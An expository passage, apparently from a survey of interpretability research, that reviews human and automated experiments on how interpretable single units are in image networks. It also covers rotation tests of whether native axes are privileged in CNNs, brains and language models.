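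The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels with a patch of uniform colour. They searched for the patch positions that left the activation highest and lowest. Participants saw the original photograph and these two altered copies, and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for instance, the right choice is the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

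The experiment tested workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, on 18 units of GoogLeNet. Fifty people took part in each of five conditions, which differed only in the references.

| References | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nine feature visualizations | 67–68% |
| Nine natural exemplars | 66–67% |
| Five exemplars and four visualizations | 66–67% |
| Exemplars blurred everywhere except the most important patch | 66–67% |
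| None | 60% |

All four kinds of reference helped, but only by about seven points. None was significantly better than the others, not even the blurred exemplars, which come close to showing people which part matters. Synthetic images therefore did not prove better at isolating the cause of a unit's response, which was the main argument for using them.

People scored 60% without references because the altered photographs themselves contain clues. Two simple rules that need no information about the unit did better, at 63%. One is to choose the copy in which the main object is more visible. The other is to choose the copy whose patch covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky.

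Carelessness among participants is unlikely to explain the low scores. Zimmermann and Borowski took the test themselves and beat the online workers by only 1 to 6 points. When the online workers did the original task, they also reproduced the earlier advantage of exemplars.

For most units, people predicted at or slightly above chance. They did well on one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black together, and clearly worse than chance on another. They tended to do better when the two patches had very different effects on the unit's activation.

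That last result is one reason not to compare the 67% here directly with the 92% in the original task. The original query images came from opposite ends of the dataset's activation range, while these are two copies of one photograph, and both may still activate the unit. A square patch of fixed size is also imprecise, since it may cover only part of what matters or several things at once. The experiment gives causal evidence about what in the image affects the unit, but it doesn't test how the unit affects the rest of the network.

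### Nine networks compared

GoogLeNet is a small network by later standards. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel asked whether larger and more accurate networks have units that are easier to understand. They had reason to think so, because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's and may therefore rely on features that people recognise. Networks with more units also have less need for superposition, so each unit could be less ambiguous.

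They compared nine networks:

- GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights;
- three other convolutional networks of older design: ResNet-50, the wider WideResNet-50 and the deeper DenseNet-201;
- ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million weights;
- ViT-B, a vision transformer;
- versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained by a method called CLIP, which matches images to captions, on 400 million images;
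- a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool a network.

They drew 84 units at random from each network, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it, so that layers with many units would not dominate. In the transformers they sampled only the feedforward layers. Altogether, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. The results come from the about 76,000 responses that passed the checks for attention and effort.

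With natural exemplars, people were right about 80% of the time for each of the nine networks. Few of the differences between networks were statistically significant. No network gave better results than GoogLeNet, and people did somewhat worse with ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformers. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people did no better with the more accurate ones.

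Feature visualizations were again less helpful than exemplars in all seven networks for which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made them. The researchers made none for the transformers because no method produced convincing images. Training a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial examples made its visualizations much more useful, but people still did far better with exemplars.

The result is good evidence that larger networks don't automatically have more readable units. It is weaker evidence about superposition, because a larger network trained on more data may also learn more features, so the number of features per unit could stay the same or rise.

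Scores differed far more between units of the same network than between networks. In a pilot study of two networks, the standard deviation between units was about 15 points. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether two properties predict which units people find easy. A unit might be easier if it responds to one small area of an image, because a viewer can find that area. It might also be easier if it responds to few images, since it may then be tuned to something specific. Neither property was meaningfully related to the scores. A layer's depth didn't predict the scores well either, except in the two CLIP networks, where later layers were easier.

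### Less extreme images

People scored 80% on query images from the far ends of a unit's activation range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme query images. They kept the reference images the same but took the strongly activating query image from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating one from the matching low percentile.

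| Strong query image | With natural exemplars | With feature visualizations |
|---|---|---|
| Near the maximum | about 80% | lower, but above chance |
| 99th percentile | steep drop | close to chance |
| 95th percentile | lower again | not tested |
| 85th percentile | lowest | not tested |

The drop at the first step is the most surprising, because an image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 photographs do. Visualizations were almost useless for recognising such an image. Exemplars still helped, but much less than before. The size of the drop varied from unit to unit, and good performance on a unit in the easy version did not guarantee good performance in the harder ones.

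However, the images change more than the percentile suggests. One per cent of ImageNet is as many photographs as ten of its 1,000 classes contain, so if the reference images all show one breed of dog, a query image from the 99th percentile may well show something else.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel considered whether this makes the harder versions unfair. If a unit's activations formed separate clusters, the reference and query images might come from different clusters and reflect different behaviour. They plotted the activations of 15 units and found a single peak with smoothly falling tails. But these units came from GoogLeNet, not the two networks in the harder experiments, and a smooth tail can still contain different kinds of image at different activation levels.

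### An automated version of the task

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a calculation based on DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people.

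Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query image q and a set of references E. Write q⁺ and q⁻ for the strong and weak query images, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the strong and weak references. The calculation first finds how much closer each query image is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

It then turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

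p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))).

For example, suppose the strong query image has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the weak query image has a similarity of 0.35 to the strong references and 0.45 to the weak ones. Then Δ⁺ is 0.3, Δ⁻ is −0.1 and the difference is 0.4. With α set to 5 for illustration, p is 0.88. If Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ were equal, p would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

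The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 trials. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel fitted only one number to human data, the constant α, using 5% of the units that people had judged. The calculation uses no information about the unit except the images, and it produces no description of what the images have in common.

The machine scores nevertheless correlate closely with human scores, at 0.80 across individual units. Because each human score rests on only about 30 responses, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate that noise limits this correlation to about 0.82. Across whole networks the correlation was 0.98, but that is an easier test. Two older similarity models did about as well on it, although their correlations for individual units were only 0.50 and 0.70.

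A stronger test was to predict human scores before collecting them. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel computed predicted scores for all the units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that people had not yet judged, and picked the 42 highest and 42 lowest in each network. The highest predictions averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. When 236 new participants did the task, they found the first group easiest and the second hardest, with randomly chosen units in between. Their scores were close to the predictions (correlation 0.85). The method still scores some units too high and others too low, but it is accurate enough for large comparisons.

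### How scores vary within a network

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models, using natural exemplars. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest.

Individual units varied widely around these averages. The best units scored around 0.95 in nearly every model, so most of the difference between models came from their worst units. In many models, the scores formed a single peak with a tail of harder units. The models with the widest spread had two groups of units, one with scores like those in other models and another with scores only slightly above 0.5. A network with an average of 0.80 can therefore have mostly fairly readable units, or many very readable units and a sizeable group that is barely readable.

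More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. This pattern did not appear with exemplars in the nine-network experiment, which compared far fewer networks. The same trade-off appeared during the training of one ResNet-50. Its average score was above chance even before training, apparently because many of its units already responded to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell over the remaining 99 passes as accuracy improved. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise. They have not tested this directly, though the exemplars of the units whose scores fell most are consistent with it.

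Wider layers had slightly higher scores, as expected if extra units reduce superposition. The correlation between width and score is only 0.26 across individual layers, though it rises to 0.94 when convolutional and linear layers are averaged in five groups by width. Width may also vary with other properties, such as depth, so this is weak support for the superposition explanation.

### How current the evidence is

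Most of the networks people judged in these experiments are old. GoogLeNet dates from 2014 and ResNet-50 from 2015, and the newest design, ConvNeXt, is from 2022. The automated comparison includes a few later models, such as ConvNeXt V2 and EVA-02, both from 2023. But Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel checked their method against people only on the older networks, so relying on its scores for the newer ones means assuming that it works equally well on them.

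Other automated tests use similarity models in place of people. *AutoPsych*, for example, uses an odd-one-out task to measure how consistent a unit's strongest images are, and applies it to dictionary elements as well as single units. Such methods make newer image models easy to test, but a high score means only that the images are similar according to a model of human vision.

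## What does above-chance human performance show about the code?

People pick the right image for a unit about 80% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This does not establish that the network gives each feature its own unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, who ran the largest of these experiments, acknowledge that their approach assumes axis-aligned features. They defend the assumption by noting that participants do better than chance, so studying a network this way "does not seem to be entirely misguided", but they add that "that alone does not exclude other coding schemes".

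### The argument in steps

The tempting version of the argument runs like this:

1. Explaining a network unit by unit makes sense only if each feature has its own unit.
2. People who see explanations of units predict the units' responses better than chance.
3. People could not do this if features were patterns over many units.
4. So each feature has its own unit, at least roughly.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel assume the first step and measured the second. They never assert the third, and without it the conclusion doesn't follow.

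Units can be explained one at a time even when the code is not axis-aligned. For example, the motor cortex neurons that Georgopoulos studied form a population code, but someone who knew one neuron's preferred direction could predict fairly well which of two reaches would make it fire more.

The claim that people beat chance is well supported for the most extreme images, but "chance" should mean what people score without an explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines an explanation's usefulness as

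P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

By this measure, the explanations account for almost all of the accuracy above 50% in the original experiment on GoogLeNet, but for only about seven percentage points in the experiment with covered patches.

People can succeed at the test even under a population code, as the rotated two-unit example shows. Unit 1 is highest when features A and B are both present and lowest when neither is. Unit 2 is highest for A without B and lowest for B without A. If people can recognise A and B, nine images from each end of a unit's activation range make its pattern easy to see. A careful observer would then score 100% on both units, although each carries a mix of the two features.

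### How a unit with ten features can score 81%

An idealised model, constructed here for illustration, extends this to units with more features. Suppose a unit responds equally to k unrelated features, such as dogs, bridges and striped cloth. Each image that activates it strongly shows one of them, chosen at random. The observer recognises every feature perfectly and picks the query image that shares a feature with any of the nine strong references, or guesses if there is no match.

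The chance that a given reference fails to match the strong query image is 1 − 1/k. The chance that all nine fail is this number to the ninth power, and the observer then guesses wrong half the time. The expected accuracy is therefore

1 − 0.5(1 − 1/k)⁹.

| Features per unit (k) | Trials with no matching reference | Expected accuracy | Pairs of references that match each other |
|---|---|---|---|
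| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 13% | 93% | 20% |
| 10 | 39% | 81% | 10% |
| 20 | 63% | 68% | 5% |

A unit with ten unrelated features scores about as well as the average unit in the human experiments. Its nine references show about six different things on average, so an observer would find nothing common to all of them. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe a similar case for a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. If a direction mixes ten concepts, its ten strongest sentences may show one concept each, and a reader will see no pattern. But the image task requires only one matching reference, not a pattern common to all nine.

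The measures that Pohl and colleagues proposed quantify how much information such a unit carries about any one of its features. Suppose each of the ten features appears in 1% of images, never two together, and the unit is simply on or off. When the unit is on, the probability that the image shows a dog rises from 1% to 10%. The unit's sensitivity to dogs is 0.42 and its specificity is 0.07, so it carries information about dogs, but most of its variation comes from the other nine features.

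Units seem less interpretable when people are asked to name what they see. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. They showed people 100 synthetic images for each unit and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. In the two hidden layers they tested, at least 80% of viewers said yes for only 3–4% of units. In the output layer, where training assigns one class to each unit, they did so for 59% of units. These results suggest that matching images is much easier than finding a unit's meaning, although the comparison with the 80% score for matching is not a fair one, because synthetic images are harder to read than photographs and viewers had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

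Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, ran into the same problem when they automated the task. Their program follows the same rule as the idealised observer, picking the query image most similar to any of the nine strong references. Its accuracy was often at the ceiling and carried little information about differences between units, so they preferred to use the average similarity between all pairs of a unit's five strongest images.

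As the number of features rises from one to five, accuracy falls only from 100% to 93%, while the share of matching pairs (last column of the table) falls from 100% to 20%, which is why pairs are more revealing. However, the index is only as good as the similarity measure it uses. The measure Klindt and colleagues used agreed with people's choices reasonably well in the earlier layers of a ResNet-50, but less well in later ones.

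### Two networks with the same average

A very different network could also average 80%. Suppose that 60% of its units each carry one recognisable feature, so that people are always right about them, and that people can only guess about the other 40%. The average is

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%.

In a network made up entirely of ten-feature units, the observer finds a match in 61% of trials and guesses in the other 39%. The split is almost the same in the mixed network, even though most of its units have a feature of their own and no unit in the ten-feature network does. The guesses in the mixed network all fall on particular units, while those in the ten-feature network are spread across the trials of every unit.

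Scores for individual units would help distinguish the two cases. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used ten different trials per unit and had three people answer each one. The ten-feature units would all have the same true score, but with this design luck would still spread their measured scores with a standard deviation of about 10 points. In the mixed network, the standard deviation would be about 25 points. The researchers found 15 points in their pilot study, which is between the two, although the pilot may have had a different amount of noise. The automated scores that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel computed suggest that networks differ. In many networks the scores had a single peak, as they would in the ten-feature network, but the most variable networks also had a group of units close to chance.

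Answers to individual trials would be more informative. If all three people get some of a unit's trials right but split on others, the unit probably responds to several things. If people split on nearly all of its trials, they can't tell what it responds to. Confidence ratings could also help. With natural exemplars, confident answers were right more often for almost all of the nine networks, so people have some idea when they are guessing. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released every choice with its confidence rating, reaction time and images, so other researchers could run this analysis without recruiting participants.

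Another test is to show fewer references. One reference is enough for an ideal observer to recognise a one-feature unit, so the mixed network would still average 80%. The ten-feature network would fall to 55%, because a single reference matches the query image only one time in ten.

Borowski and colleagues varied the number of references, and accuracy fell from 91% with nine strong and nine weak ones to 73% with a single strong one. The model predicts a fall from 90% to 58% if every unit has six features, and no fall if the units are a mixture of clear and opaque ones. The actual result is about halfway between these predictions. This doesn't show that half the units are polysemantic, because real people need several photographs even for a one-feature unit. The participants also lost the weak references, which may have helped them rule out the wrong image.

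### Why the strongest images flatter a unit

The idealised model gives a unit's features equal weights. With unequal weights, a polysemantic unit can look even more as if it represents a single feature, because its largest activations come mainly from the features with the largest weights.

Suppose that 1% of the photographs in a dataset show dogs and the rest show many unrelated things. In every photograph, the subject's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A unit gives dogs a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0.5. Only dogs can push its activation above 0.5, so the strongest 0.5% of photographs all show dogs. At the 99th percentile, where the activation is just under 0.5, about 199 photographs in 200 show something else. An observer who has seen only the strongest images will call the unit a dog detector. They will be right every time on equally extreme query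 images, but little better than chance on images from the 99th percentile.

When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used less extreme query images, people's scores fell steeply but stayed above chance. One possible explanation is that the unit responds to several features with unequal weights. Another is that it responds to a single feature that is fainter in these images and harder for people to see.

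Gale and colleagues examined the whole range of a unit's responses, not only the strongest. They measured how AlexNet's units responded to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. For one unit, 59 of the 60 photographs that produced the strongest responses showed monarch butterflies. That unit easily meets an earlier criterion for an object detector, which required more than three quarters of a unit's top 60 images to show the same kind of object. But those 59 photographs were only about 5% of the 1,241 butterfly photographs. The rest were scattered across the unit's whole range, and 72 of them produced a response of zero.

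Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separated butterflies from everything else. More than 99% of the photographs above it showed something other than a butterfly. But only about one photograph in 580 shows a monarch, so even if a unit responded to every monarch and to only 5% of the other photographs, about 97% of the photographs it responded to would show something else. The unit separates butterflies from most other images quite well, so it is informative about them, but it does not respond exclusively to them.

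A unit's strongest examples also depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied units of BERT, a language model from 2018, by collecting the sentences that activated each unit most. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and included dates, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. On average, a unit showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. A person who had seen only the Quora sentences might predict the unit's response to new Quora questions very well without knowing how it responds to other text. The human experiments on image networks have the same weakness, since they take both the reference and query images from ImageNet.

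### Solving trials by category

Colin and colleagues found that people can sometimes solve a trial without discovering what the unit responds to. In one of their examples, the weak references show monkeys, so a participant can reject the query image that shows a monkey and choose the other, even if it is hard to say what the strong references have in common. Similarly, the strongest images for a unit that responds to fish scales show fish and the weakest may show dogs, so anyone who can tell a fish from a dog will get the trial right without noticing the scales.

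The idealised model can include this shortcut. Let e be the share of trials in which the observer can reject the weak query image because of its category. A wrong answer now requires that no strong reference matches, that the shortcut isn't available and that the guess is wrong, so the expected accuracy is

1 − 0.5(1 − 1/k)⁹(1 − e).

If the shortcut works in half the trials, a unit with twenty unrelated features scores 84% instead of 68%.

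To prevent the shortcut, Colin and colleagues tried to fill both panels with the same kinds of thing. They took the ImageNet labels of the strong references and searched the unit's 400 weakest images for nine with the same labels. If there weren't enough, they accepted images from a broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general. Within four rounds, they found matching images for all but one of the 80 units, and they dropped that one. If both panels show fish, for instance, participants can't tell them apart by category and have to look for something like the scales.

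With this control, accuracy on single units of ResNet-50 was 76.2%, compared with 78.8% in a separate group of participants without it. This small difference could mean that people rarely relied on the shortcut, or that the control often failed to remove it. Colin and colleagues inspected the trials and reported "only partial success". Broader categories make the match looser, since a panel of golden retrievers may appear opposite a panel of assorted dogs. The control also doesn't match the query images. If only one of them shows a fish, people can still choose it because the strong references show fish.

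If a unit responds to fish in general, someone who sorts by category and chooses the fish has understood it. Sorting by category misleads when the unit responds to something narrower than the category, or to several things that share little except that they aren't monkeys.

### What to compare the score with

An 80% score favours an axis-aligned code only if units would score lower under a population code. Comparing the score with the 50% baseline doesn't test this, because 50% is the score of an observer who learns nothing from the images. In the automated scoring by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, the units of a ResNet-50 scored above chance even before training. A better baseline is the score for arbitrary directions in the same layer. If the units have no special role, a random weighted sum of them should be about as easy to understand as a single unit.

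Bolukbasi and colleagues made this comparison in BERT. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen it. Both of them found a pattern in:

- 80% of the sets that activated a single unit most strongly;
- 82% of the sets that activated a random direction most strongly;
- 14% of the sets chosen at random.

The units look highly meaningful against a baseline of random sentences, but they have no advantage over random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the way BERT places similar sentences close together in activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours and have something in common.

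The study covered only 25 units and 33 random directions, and participants looked for patterns rather than predicting responses. The activations came from the end of BERT's last layer, where no nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Units there should have little or no advantage, according to the symmetry argument. Units that feed directly into a ReLU might have an advantage, so the result may not hold for image networks. But it shows that units can score highly where they are no more meaningful than other directions.

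For image networks, the 80% score is evidence that single units carry partial information about things people recognise, but not that each unit carries one feature. If units clearly outscored random directions in the same layer, that would be evidence that features tend to align with the native basis. The automated score makes this comparison easy to run, since Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's method works for any direction in activation space.

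A tie would be harder to interpret, because random directions can also seem easy to interpret when people see only the most extreme images. Suppose a layer has a perfect axis-aligned code with 512 units and 512 features. Each ImageNet photograph shows one feature, again at a strength between 0 and 1, so each feature has about 2,500 photographs. A random direction gives every feature a different weight. If the weights come from a bell curve, the largest is on average about a tenth larger than the next. The 200 photographs furthest along this direction will then mostly show a single feature, perhaps with one or two others mixed in. People would score close to 100% on both the random direction and the units. To separate the two, the comparison has to include images with weaker activations, where the direction's other features begin to appear but a one-feature unit still responds to the same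 feature.

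## Are single units more meaningful than arbitrary directions?

An early comparison of single units with random directions in image classifiers found no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most activated a unit in a late layer, then the images that lay furthest along a random direction. For both handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a unit. The researchers concluded that meaning belongs to the activation space as a whole, not to individual units.

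The researchers judged rows of images by eye, without any scoring. They looked only at the most extreme images, where a tie between single units and arbitrary directions is compatible with either a single-unit code or a population code.

### Counting concept detectors before and after a rotation

Zhou, Bau and colleagues scored the axes over a whole dataset to test two hypotheses in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). The first is that most directions in activation space are interpretable, so units are too, but no more than other directions. The second is that interpretable directions are unusual and training lines them up with units. Under the first hypothesis, rotating the axes should change which concepts they match but not how many. Under the second, they should match fewer.

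To get a list of concepts, the researchers first combined several existing datasets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts. Most are objects, scenes and parts of objects, and the rest are materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show a concept.

They also needed a rule for when a unit matches a concept. For each unit, they found the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations across the dataset. The locations above this level form the unit's region, M. If L is the area labelled with a concept, the overlap score, called intersection over union, is

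IoU = (area in both M and L) / (area in M or L or both),

with both areas summed over the images. The score is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they don't touch. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04, and a unit that passes for several concepts keeps only the best match. The result for a layer is the number of different concepts that its units detect.

A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If lamps cover 0.5% of the total image area and the unit's region is the same size, the unit passes when just 7.7% of its region falls on lamps. That is about fifteen times the overlap expected by chance, so the unit carries information about lamps, but more than 90% of its region lies on other things. A "detector" in this sense is interpretable to some degree but may be far from exclusive to one concept.

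Zhou and colleagues applied this procedure to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which they had trained to recognise types of scene. They then rotated the layer's activations at random, with all rotations equally likely, and scored the new axes in the same way. They found 80% fewer distinct concepts than with the original units.

They also rotated the axes part of the way, using fractional powers Q^α of the full rotation Q, where α = 0 leaves the axes unchanged and α = 1 gives the full rotation. The number of detectors fell as α rose. They repeated the full rotation ten times on two other AlexNets, one trained on a larger set of scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell further in the scene network, which had more to begin with.

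For this layer, the result is strong evidence against the first hypothesis. One example also suggests how judging by eye could have produced a tie. After the rotation, the top images for the best head detector still looked highly consistent, but its overlap score across the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

### Why accuracy survived the rotation

Zhou and colleagues also checked that the rotated activations were still useful to the network. They froze the convolutional layers, reset the layers above them, and retrained those on either the original or the rotated activations. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with the rotated ones, so the rotation had preserved the information even though it removed most of the concept detectors.

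Zhou and colleagues' retraining result is compatible with Brown and colleagues' finding that retraining could not repair a network after a rotation. Brown and colleagues applied the rotation just before a nonlinearity, while Zhou and colleagues applied it afterwards, just before a weighted sum that can undo it exactly. One could therefore have predicted Zhou and colleagues' result from algebra alone. It doesn't tell us whether the network would have learned equally well if its nonlinearities had acted along other axes from the start.

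### How far the 80% figure can be trusted

The size of the drop depends on counting distinct concepts, since several units can match the same one. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used a similar overlap score to compare units in VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, with 1,825 concepts. The 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer matched only 93 different concepts, and some concepts, such as aeroplanes and heads, matched more than one unit.

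A rotation could therefore reduce the count of different concepts without making the axes less interpretable. If 100 axes matched 50 different concepts before a rotation and 10 afterwards, the count would fall by 80% even though all 100 axes still matched a concept. This probably does not fully explain the drop in AlexNet, because Zhou and colleagues also compared the best unit for a concept with the best rotated axis for it, and the unit had the higher overlap score in most of their examples.

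The fixed vocabulary causes other errors. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses a unit's response to anything Broden doesn't label. A label can also be wrong or too narrow, as with a unit that the method labelled "crosswalk" and people described as "horizontal lines". For units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people had found interpretable, online raters approved the method's labels 71% of the time and human descriptions 91% of the time. The same vocabulary applies to both sets of axes, so these errors probably didn't cause the drop, but they make the number of detectors a poor estimate of how many units are meaningful.

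Zhou and colleagues rotated only AlexNet, a design from 2012, so it is also unclear how well the result applies to other networks. Many later convolutional networks include batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. When the researchers added it to AlexNet, the number of detectors fell considerably. They suspect that batch normalisation lets the axes rotate more easily as the network learns. If so, the native axes of some later networks may have a smaller advantage.

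### Do separately trained networks share axes?

Comparing networks with each other avoids the need for concept labels. If a network's axes are arbitrary, the axes of two separately trained networks should be unrelated, and rotating one network's axes should not make them match the other's any less. If the networks tend to learn the same units, rotation should reduce the match.

To measure this, one has to decide which units to compare. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, describe each unit by its tuning curve, the list of its activations across a set of images. They shift and scale each curve so that its mean is 0 and its length is 1. The product of two curves, xᵢ·yⱼ, is then the correlation between unit i in one network and unit j in the other. The agreement between networks X and Y is

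s(X, Y) = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ xᵢ·yⱼ,

where Pᵢⱼ is the share of the matching that goes to units i and j. If X has Nₓ units and Y has Nᵧ, each unit in X has a total share of 1/Nₓ and each unit in Y a total share of 1/Nᵧ. When the networks are the same size, the best solution pairs the units one to one, and s is the average correlation within the pairs. When the sizes differ, some units have to split their share between partners, which is why the matching is "soft".

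The soft matching distance, d, uses squared distances between curves instead of correlations. The squared distance between two curves of length 1 is 2 − 2xᵢ·yⱼ. Since the shares add up to 1, d² = 2 − 2s.

A simpler method would match every unit to its most similar partner, even if several units shared the same one. Khosla and Williams show why this inflates the scores of wide networks. Suppose X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, and Z has six units that copy all of them. The simpler method gives a perfect score to X and Z and to Y and Z, but zero to X and Y. Soft matching gives each unit in X a share of 1/3 and each unit in Z a share of 1/6, so half of each X unit's share has to go to unrelated units. The score for X and Z is therefore 3 × 1/6 = 0.5.

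Khosla and Williams used this measure on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR photographs. They held one network fixed and gradually rotated the other. Agreement was highest with the native axes and fell as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. The same pattern appeared with networks that differed only in their random starting weights, with two different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and with networks trained on different sets of classes.

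Brown and colleagues found that matched units in separately trained networks agreed poorly, and in most cases less well than in untrained networks. The two findings are compatible, because agreement can be low and still be higher than it is after a rotation. Khosla and Williams describe the axes as similar, "though obviously not identical". They add that most hidden units have no meaning they can identify, so an axis can recur across networks without representing anything people can name.

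### Vision, hearing and the brain

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to hearing and to the brain in a larger project, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They first presented the results at a conference, and the full study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They found consistent axes across different people's brains, and across artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives. The axes of a brain system also agreed with those of networks trained on the same sense.

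They report that these axes have advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to the areas that use the information. These advantages could explain why a brain would favour certain axes, but they don't show that the axes arose because of them.

Some of the brain evidence comes from functional MRI, which measures voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain very many neurons. If neurons with similar responses lie close together, a voxel can have consistent tuning even when its individual neurons are noisy or mixed. A privileged voxel axis is therefore weaker evidence about single neurons than a privileged unit is about an artificial layer.

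Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, looked for the main patterns in such recordings using non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each voxel's responses as a sum of shared components and allows no negative values. Whether a value is negative depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the axes changes the components the method finds. In the ventral stream, a pathway involved in recognising objects, they found components that respond selectively to faces, places, bodies, text and food. Each component has weights on a sparse set of voxels. The native axes matter to such a code even though each feature is spread over several of them.

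In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks benefit from having the usual axes. They trained 180 small image classifiers with an extra term in the loss. For half of them, the term rewarded a layer for matching the units of a reference network, and for the other half it penalised a match. The networks that matched the reference were more accurate at every layer tested, and the difference grew with depth.

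The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the axes, though, because soft matching, the measure of agreement, also depends on what information the layer holds. A penalty for resembling a successful network may push a layer away from useful information as well as useful axes. A better control would train networks to match a rotated copy of the reference layer, which holds the same information along different axes.

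### Twelve language models

In November 2026, de Varda and colleagues reported a rotation test on twelve language models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Mamba, which is not a transformer. They tested the residual stream, where the symmetry argument gives no reason to expect special axes.

They ran 627 sentences through the models and averaged each model's activations over the words of each sentence. They left out the first token because its activations were often far larger than the rest and had inflated the results. To compare two models, they matched each unit in the first with the single axis in the second that correlated with it most strongly on some of the sentences. They then measured each pair's correlation on other sentences and averaged over all the units. Finally, they rotated the second model's axes and repeated the matching.

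This is the simpler matching method that Khosla and Williams criticised because several units can share a partner. But rotating a layer doesn't change its width, so the advantage of wide networks should largely cancel out in a comparison of the same layer before and after rotation.

De Varda and colleagues also matched the models' axes to the brain activity of people who had read the same sentences. The recordings came from two experiments and covered voxels in the brain's language network.

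| What the axes were matched to | Native axes | Fully rotated axes | Native axes better in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of another language model | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Voxels, experiment with 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 | 12 of 12 models |
| Voxels, experiment with 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 | 12 of 12 models |

The rotation lowered agreement between models by only about 8%, but it did so in every pair. Agreement with the brain fell by about 17% in one experiment and 27% in the other. These correlations are low partly because each prediction uses a single axis and brain recordings are noisy.

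Two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed had the highest agreement of any pair, at 0.30. Rotation reduced their agreement by about as much as it did for models from different families, so whatever favours the native axes doesn't seem to depend on a shared architecture.

The next step was to match the axes to properties of language that people can name, such as whether a made-up word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, and how pleasant people find a word's meaning. On average, the native axes matched all five groups of properties better than rotated axes did, by 0.02 to 0.05. The native axes did better in nine to twelve of the twelve models, depending on the group.

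After comparing the native axes with random rotations, De Varda and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the best rotation and scored it on held-out data. It beat the native axes in all twelve models and on every target. The difference was large for the other models' units and for the linguistic properties, and smaller for the brain. A single rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each, so the advantage didn't come from tailoring the axes to one task at a time. De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical" because they do better than random rotations but worse than the optimized one.

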